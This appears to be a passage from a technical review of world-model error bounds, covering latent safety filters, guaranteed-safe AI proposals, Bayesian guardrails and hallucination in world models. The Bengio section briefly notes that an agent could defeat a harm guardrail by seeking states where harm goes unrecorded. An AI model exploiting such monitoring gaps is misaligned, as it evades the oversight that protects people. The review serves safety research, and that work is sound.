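Cao and Bansal use this method in a latent safety filter. Such filters approximate Hamilton-Jacobi reachability by learning a value function with reinforcement learning inside the world model. If the value of the predicted next latent state is too low, a learned safety policy takes over. If the world model is wrong, the value function trained in it can be wrong in the same way.

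At each step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference turns these distances into a radius. The filter then searches a ball of that radius around the next prediction for the latent state with the lowest value, and bases its decision on that state. A cap on the radius, calibrated on whole trajectories, keeps the search near the prediction.

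Cao and Bansal first tested their filter on a simulated car that speeds up by a factor of 1.5 in a slippery zone missing from the training data. The disagreement among UNISafe's networks stayed low inside the zone because they had all learned the normal speed. Another filter, ACoFi, compares the value function with its own one-step update, but this comparison also missed the change for several steps. The car hit the obstacle with both filters. The distance between predicted and inferred latent states rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

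In the second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the model's ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. When Cao and Bansal changed the model's time step or delayed its images, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures, largely because disagreement was often so high that it stopped the arm altogether, although disagreement had been too low to prevent the car's collision.

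They tested four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The runs replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions. When the images arrived ten steps late, about two thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best of the others. With a sudden forceful throw, UNISafe also rescued many. These are good results for a method that reacts to observed errors. However, the proposed actions came from fixed recordings, so the runs don't test how a planner would respond to the filter.

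The accompanying theorem is much weaker than these results. Capping the radius adds further misses, up to a share $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ of the steps, so the theorem limits the miss rate over $T$ steps to

$$\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

The simulated arm used $\alpha=0.2$, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.05$. For 100 steps, the limit on the fraction of misses is $0.2+0.1+0.17=0.47$, so the theorem allows misses on up to 47 steps. For very long runs the limit falls to 30%. The guarantee holds with 95% probability, and only if the new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. With the settings for the real arm, the limit never falls below 45%, and the guarantee holds with 75% probability.

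A step without a miss isn't necessarily safe either, because the ball covers only the error in the next latent state. The value function still evaluates everything after that step with the wrong model. The encoder also receives the model's prediction with the image, so the latent state it infers is not a fully independent check on that prediction. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee, and that filtering can violate exchangeability if the calibration data contain no recovery actions.

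### What the latent state has to keep

Every latent error bound limits the difference between a predicted latent state and one that an encoder computes. This difference can be small because the encoder discards whatever is hard to predict. In the extreme case, if an encoder maps every image to the same latent state, the prediction error is zero, and conformal prediction would correctly give a bound of zero. SLS² is trained with a term that prevents this collapse, but an encoder can still discard a single detail that matters.

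The braking vehicle from the earlier example decelerates at 4.5 m/s². At 10 m from the obstacle, it can stop in time from 5 m/s, which takes 2.8 m, but not from 10 m/s, which takes 11.1 m. If the encoder keeps the distance and drops the speed, both cases have the same latent state. A filter that receives only this state and the proposed action must make the same decision in both.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves this for any filter that works on a latent state. A better classifier doesn't help. A second encoder can recover information the first one dropped from the image, but not information the camera didn't capture.

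The problem is measured by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe recorded transitions whose cell also contains a hazard, meaning an action after which the backup manoeuvre can't prevent a failure. A filter that makes one decision per cell and refuses every recorded hazard must also refuse at least this share of the safe recorded transitions.

They tested three encoders on a simulated ball in a maze with a randomly placed block whose position was available only from camera images. They trained one encoder only for prediction, one for both prediction and safety labels, and a separate one only for safety labels. For each encoder, they trained a classifier as the filter and used conformal prediction to set its threshold so that a new hazard would pass the filter with probability at most 2%.

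| Encoder trained for | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Prediction and safety | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Safety alone | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters met the 2% target within sampling error, so the conformal guarantee did not depend on the quality of the encoder. But with the prediction encoder, the filter accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Its overall rate was still low because it detected most of the other hazards, such as walls, from the ball's position and speed.

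Mootz and colleagues confirmed the cause with 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the prediction encoder distinguished the scenes in none of the pairs, although the block was visible in the images, while the filter on the safety encoder did so in 86%. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the share from zero to only 10%, so labels alone don't ensure that an encoder keeps the information that safety depends on.

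The difference also appeared when a planner controlled the ball. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. With the safety encoder's filter, it again reached 72%, and only 7% of episodes ended in a collision. The filters on the other two encoders allowed fewer collisions, but the planner reached only 39% and 32% of the goals because they stopped it so often.

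These results come from one maze and one world model. The 2% guarantee applies only to hazards among the random actions in the recorded data, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to planner-chosen actions for future work.

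## Whether a general-purpose world model could supply certified error bounds

Each calibrated bound in the previous section covered one model of one machine doing one kind of task. Some proposals for safe AI depend on a much broader world model that predicts what an AI system's actions would do in a home, a hospital or a power grid. The guarantees in these proposals, like those of safety filters, would need a trustworthy limit on how wrong the model can be.

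### What a comparable bound would have to state

An error bound for a general-purpose world model would need a stated domain, horizon and confidence level, as the bound on one-step model error does. It would also have to hold for the actions that an optimising planner chooses, since such a planner tends to select plans whose cost or harm the model underestimates.

The bound must also use a measure of error that reflects harm. In the scalar example, the error and the safety limit have the same unit, so an error of 0.1 has a clear meaning. Pixel error is a poor measure of harm for a model that predicts images, because getting the wallpaper pattern wrong can change more pixels than leaving out a child.

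### Two proposals that depend on such a bound

Yann LeCun's "objective-driven AI" is close to predictive control with a learned model. In a 2022 position paper, he described an agent that uses a world model to predict the results of possible action sequences and carries out the one with the lowest cost. His later talks add guardrail costs, which are fixed terms that penalise predicted harm. Such an agent avoids harms that the model predicts and the cost terms recognise, but a harm that the model fails to predict incurs no penalty. The 2022 paper proves no bound on the model's error.

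*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines a world model of how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. Under the paper's definition, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possibilities. This condition serves the same purpose as the disturbance set.

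They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain the assumptions implicitly |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which developers can test against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
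| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

An abstraction is sound if its predictions always include what actually happens, even if they are vague. In the scalar example, "the next state lies within 0.1 of $1.2x+u$" is a sound abstraction if the error bound is correct.

A separate scale from 0 to 10 grades verifiers. A level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, and this bound is certain to be correct relative to the world model. If a vehicle's brakes are weaker than its model assumes, a level 9 verifier could prove that the vehicle stops in time even though it would actually crash.

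### Where the two efforts stand in late 2026

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, and that its chief executive said it would start with fundamental research. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that the company aims to build "controllable and safe" systems and a "universal world model", with no release date. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that LeCun was still arguing for world models at the RAISE summit in July. Outsiders can check little of this so far. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a September TechCrunch report, describes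 AMI Labs as a leading example of secrecy in the field.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work related to the second proposal since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. In its April 2025 call, ARIA still planned a "gatekeeper" for AI agents, built on a formal world model and safety specifications for one application domain (ARIA, 2025). That November, ARIA changed the programme's direction because frontier AI had advanced faster than the agency expected (ARIA, 2025).

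In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann sets out a revised plan, dated May 2026, that moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and verification and makes cybersecurity the first application. The plan also treats international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, and Ammann replaced David Dalrymple as director when he became technical adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call lists a further funding round that closes on 31 October 2026, with decisions due by 30 November. The programme ends in late 2027.

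This change postpones the hardest test of the idea, which is to model systems that have no source code to inspect, such as hospitals. Engineers who verify software can read the code, so their model can be nearly exact. But ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason for the change, so the decision isn't evidence that world models have failed.

### From one-step error to the probability of failure

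The simulation lemma turns a limit on one-step prediction error into a limit on the probability of harm. Error here means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the predicted distribution of the next state is within total variation $\varepsilon$ of the true one for every state and action. Let $\hat p$ be the predicted probability of failure within $T$ steps and $p$ the real one, under the same policy.

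1. Imagine a mixed run that follows the real world for the first $k$ steps and the model for the rest. Let $p_k$ be its probability of failure, so $p_0=\hat p$ and $p_T=p$.
2. The mixed runs for $k-1$ and $k$ differ only in how step $k$ happens. Before it, both follow the real world, and after it, both follow the model.
3. At that step, the two distributions of the next state differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the probabilities of failure also differ by at most $\varepsilon$.
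4. Adding up the $T$ differences gives
$$p\le\hat p+T\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ and 1,000 steps, the real probability of failure can exceed the predicted one by at most 0.1. An hour at ten steps a second has 36,000 steps, so keeping the excess below 0.01 requires $\varepsilon$ below $2.8\times10^{-7}$. Without further assumptions, the lemma's bound cannot be tightened much. If the model predicts no failures and every real step has a $10^{-4}$ chance of one, the probability of failure over 1,000 steps is 0.095, close to the bound of 0.1.

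Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar bound in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proven safe over $n$ steps is actually safe with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This is correct if $\varepsilon$ bounds the probability of an error at each step given no earlier error. If $\varepsilon$ bounds only the unconditional probability of an error at each step, the guarantee is $1-n\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 1,000 steps, the first bound is 37% and the second is zero.

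Total variation is a strict measure of model error. In the scalar example with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, a constant bias must stay below about 0.0000125 to keep the total variation under $10^{-4}$. The robust tube tolerates errors of 0.1, about 8,000 times as large, because its proof uses the feedback that corrects them. The lemma must hold even if any discrepancy leads straight to failure.

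The same argument gives a more useful measure. Let $\hat V_k(s)$ be the model's own prediction of the probability of failure from state $s$ after step $k$. Then

$$p-\hat p=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathbb E\Big[\mathbb E_{\text{real}}\,\hat V_k(s_k)-\mathbb E_{\text{model}}\,\hat V_k(s_k)\Big],$$

where the outer average is over the situations that the real system reaches just before step $k$. Errors in the wallpaper drop out because they don't change $\hat V$. However, a tiny physical error can count fully. In the braking example, the vehicle started exactly on its modelled stopping curve, and the small error of the first step raised the model's predicted probability of a crash from 0 to 1. The formula also shows where an optimiser matters, since a different policy leads to different situations and therefore to a different average.

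### Whether samples can establish the error

For a model of images, nobody can measure the total variation between the model's predictions and the true distribution from samples alone. Suppose that in one particular situation the model predicts $k$ equally likely outcomes. The model might be exactly right, or it might be that only a randomly chosen half of those outcomes can occur, each equally likely, in which case the total variation is 0.5. Samples cannot distinguish these two cases unless an outcome repeats, and the chance of a repeat among $n$ samples is at most about $n^2/k$. For $k=2^{100}$, the number of patterns that 100 black or white pixels can form, a trillion samples have less than a one in a million chance of containing a repeat.

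The number of samples needed to detect even this large error therefore grows with $\sqrt k$. Detection is usually harder with real records, because a camera rarely captures exactly the same situation twice. To combine data from different situations, the designer needs an assumption about how they are related, such as the smoothness constants discussed earlier.

A single yes-or-no event, such as harm following a plan that the model rated as safe, is much easier to test. If the event doesn't occur in 29,956 independent trials, its probability is below $10^{-4}$ at 95% confidence, however many outcomes are possible. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without intervention and so probably fails less than once per million miles. That distance gives only 63% confidence in the claim, and 95% would require three million miles. They also point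 out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles, which would invalidate the bound.

Such a test covers one planner under one set of conditions. A general-purpose world model is attractive because designers could reuse it for new planners and new tasks, but they would have to repeat the test for each one.

### Objections to a certified model of the open world

There is no agreed list of the variables that describe the state of an open world. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model needs only enough detail to express the specification. The harm-weighted formula supports this, because errors in irrelevant variables cancel, but the designer must still know which variables are relevant. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one critic asks how to prove that a program's innocent-looking messages won't trigger an unknown bug in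 a database server elsewhere. The proof would need the code of every server the program might reach.

The domain is also open, so new situations keep arising. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that they will, since powerful AI is likely to create some of them. The best response is to restrict the domain. In their design for an autonomous vehicle, monitors check whether the vehicle is still in the conditions its model covers, and a backup system with a smaller specification takes over if it isn't. The design has the same structure as a safety filter, on a larger scale. It can work if the backup's assumptions hold outside the domain, but each new domain then needs its own bound.

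People react to what an AI system does, so no fixed distribution describes their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and verifying safety for all of them. This is a disturbance set for people, and like a wide error bound, it restricts what the system can do. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 m from a car's lane and could run towards it at 3 m/s. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² and must stop before the pedestrian can reach the lane, it can drive at most 3.3 m/s (12 km/h). It would have to slow down like this for everyone on the pavement.

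The objection about unmodelled mechanisms is the hardest to answer. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get data about initial conditions that is accurate enough to derive strong guarantees. Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe systems, replied in the comments that known physical laws already describe everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers can design systems whose safety is provable.

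Both sides are partly right, because we can know the fundamental laws and still lack a usable model of a liver. Another commenter objected that scientists mostly use empirical data to connect one level of description to the next, and that engineers add large margins where the connection is poor. The error in an empirical law must also be estimated from data, so the question of what samples can establish remains. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that biological safety proofs would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro's reply is much stronger for a lock or a chip than for a medicine.

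Dalrymple and colleagues reply to all these objections that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't supply the missing error bound. Some safety arguments also require far fewer assumptions about the world than others. If a machine is safe whenever its power is off, for example, the argument requires a reliable switch but no model of the machine's users.

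### Cautious predictions from many hypotheses

If no single model is certain, a designer can keep several and trust the most pessimistic plausible one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study this approach for a guardrail that rejects an action if its possible harm is too likely. They start from a countable set of theories, each with a prior probability, and update the probabilities with data $D$. For an action in context $x$, the cautious theory is

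$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_\tau\ P(\tau\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D).$$

If the true theory is in the set of candidates and has a nonzero prior probability, then after some number $N$ of independent observations, the cautious theory's probability of harm is provably at least as high as the true probability.

Before $N$, the cautious theory can be too optimistic. Suppose the true theory has posterior probability 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.5, while a false theory has posterior probability 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.1. The products of posterior and harm probability are 0.05 and 0.09, so the guardrail uses the false theory and underestimates the harm probability by a factor of five. The result doesn't give a value for $N$, just as the theorem for the predictive safety filter doesn't give the size of the tolerable error.

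Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for dependent data that hold with a chosen probability. For example, if 1,000 theories are equally likely at the start, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's probability always stays above $0.05/1{,}000$. A guardrail can keep every theory above that level and use the highest probability of harm that any of them assigns. It discards a false theory once the data favour the true one over it by about 20,000 to one.

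How long that takes depends on the states at which the data are collected. Suppose two theories give the scalar system slopes of 1.2 and 1.25, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. Separating them that clearly takes about 220 steps on average at $x=0.3$ and about 7,900 at $x=0.05$. At $x=0$, no amount of data can separate them.

This is the most promising answer to uncertainty about the model's form, because it replaces one assumed model with a large set. But someone still has to ensure that the set contains the true theory. Bengio and colleagues note that if it doesn't, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. Such a theory may predict ordinary steps very well and still miss a rare hazard, because relative entropy is an average and rare events contribute little to it.

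They also describe how an agent could defeat the guardrail. If the model detects harm from a recorded variable, the agent can look for unusual states in which harm has occurred but the record shows none.

### A world model recovered from a capable agent

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system is capable enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that gives this argument some support. The theorem applies to an agent that achieves every goal made of up to $n$ sequential sub-goals with a probability at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable.

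The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. An algorithm offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, for example that a certain transition happens at most $r$ times in a series of attempts, or more than $r$ times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the point at which it switches reveals the probability of the transition. The model recovered in this way has an error of at most

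$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for every transition with true probability $P$.

This result comes closest of those here to a certified error bound for a general agent, but it is weak for rare events. With a failure rate of $\delta=0.1$ and goals of depth 101, the recovered model's error on a transition of probability 0.5 is at most 0.075. For a transition of probability 0.0001, the bound is 0.0015, which is 15 times the probability itself, so the model could assign zero probability to a one in ten thousand crash. Reducing the bound to the size of the probability would take goals with about 22,000 sub-goals. For nearly perfect agents, the error falls faster with goal depth $n$, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt n+1/n$. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent may not have learned some rare transitions.

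The assumptions exclude much of what matters for safety. The environment must be finite, fully observed and unchanging, and every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible accidents. Checking $\delta$ would also require knowing the best achievable probability of success, which depends on the dynamics one wants to learn.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent performed well on average. This suggests that the method can work even when the theorem gives no useful bound, but the average error over all transitions is a poor guide to the error on rare ones.

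Later work relaxes some assumptions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) replaces the assumption of uniform competence with one of competence on the goals tied to a particular transition, because no real agent handles every task equally well. This suits safety better because a designer could concentrate on the few transitions that lead to harm. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the approach to partial observability and stochasticity.

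### Errors measured in large world models

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated control tasks and kept another 10 tasks for testing. They use "hallucination" for predictions that look plausible but differ from the real dynamics, and distinguish three kinds.

- The encoder misreads the scene. In one example, it reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data.
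- The prediction hardly depends on the action.
- The predicted sequence becomes physically impossible, as when the ball in a game of Pong jumps back into play after a point.

Any of these would break a safety filter, and the first would do so before it predicted a single step.

Without further training, the model's predicted videos of the new tasks were much less accurate than repeating the last frame, and shuffling the actions hardly changed its prediction error. The squared pixel error of its reconstructions was about 120 times as large as on familiar tasks. After Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories per task and trained the model further, its predictions were more accurate than repeating the last frame. With trajectories chosen to target likely hallucinations, the average score of a planner using the model rose from 0.28 to 0.33. A random policy scores 0.12.

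The experiments support the paper's conclusion that hallucination is a problem of data coverage well for tasks on which someone can collect data first. Large encoders trained on other data also reconstructed the new tasks about as well as the familiar ones, so broad data can fix part of the problem in advance. But a certified bound has to hold before the system enters a new situation, and the number of points needed to cover a domain grows exponentially with its dimension.

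Hansen and Wang also offer three warning signals that need no labels. The first compares a predicted latent state with the result of decoding it to an image and encoding it again. The second measures how much a prediction changes while the model generates it, and the third measures how much it varies between random seeds. On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal's rank correlation with the error of the predicted video was about 0.80 in absolute value. That makes the signals useful for run-time checks, which ARIA's revised programme also includes. But a correlation doesn't bound the error in any single case, and the error here measures differences in pixels rather than harm. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their results carry over to real robots or to models with billions of parameters.

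*MEND* (2026) also detects hallucinations during operation and tries to correct the affected part of the latent state. It calls a prediction hallucination-free if the latent state at every step lies in the set allowed for that step. If that set contains everything that could happen, this definition is too weak for safety. For example, a model that always predicts that a car will stop in time satisfies the definition whenever stopping is possible, even if a crash is likely.

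Language models can act as world models too. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests them in explicit, controllable environments and distinguishes errors of perception, memory, causality and uncertainty. The frontier models it tested did not reliably avoid many of these kinds of errors.

### Impossible, unproved and undone

Some versions of a certified bound are impossible. Samples alone can't certify the total variation over a rich set of outcomes, and no calculation can account for a mechanism that every hypothesis omits. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove more broadly that a system can't be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, where safe means that it never makes a false claim, trusted means that people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent means that it always matches or exceeds human capability. These definitions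 require perfection without limiting the task, so the result doesn't rule out a small error probability in a stated domain.

No one has proved a harm-weighted error bound that holds across many tasks for whatever plan an optimiser finds. None of the theorems above provides such a bound or rules one out. The difficulty is finding an assumption about the world that is strong enough to prove the bound and that an engineer could defend.

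A more modest measurement is possible with existing tools, but no one has made it. Hansen and Wang's data set comes with live simulators, so a researcher could pick one task, define a hazard in it, fix a planner and run each plan that the world model rates as safe. About 30,000 independent plans without an accident would show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 such plans is harmful. The result would hold only for that planner, task and simulator, but it would measure harm instead of pixel error, under the actions that an optimiser chooses.
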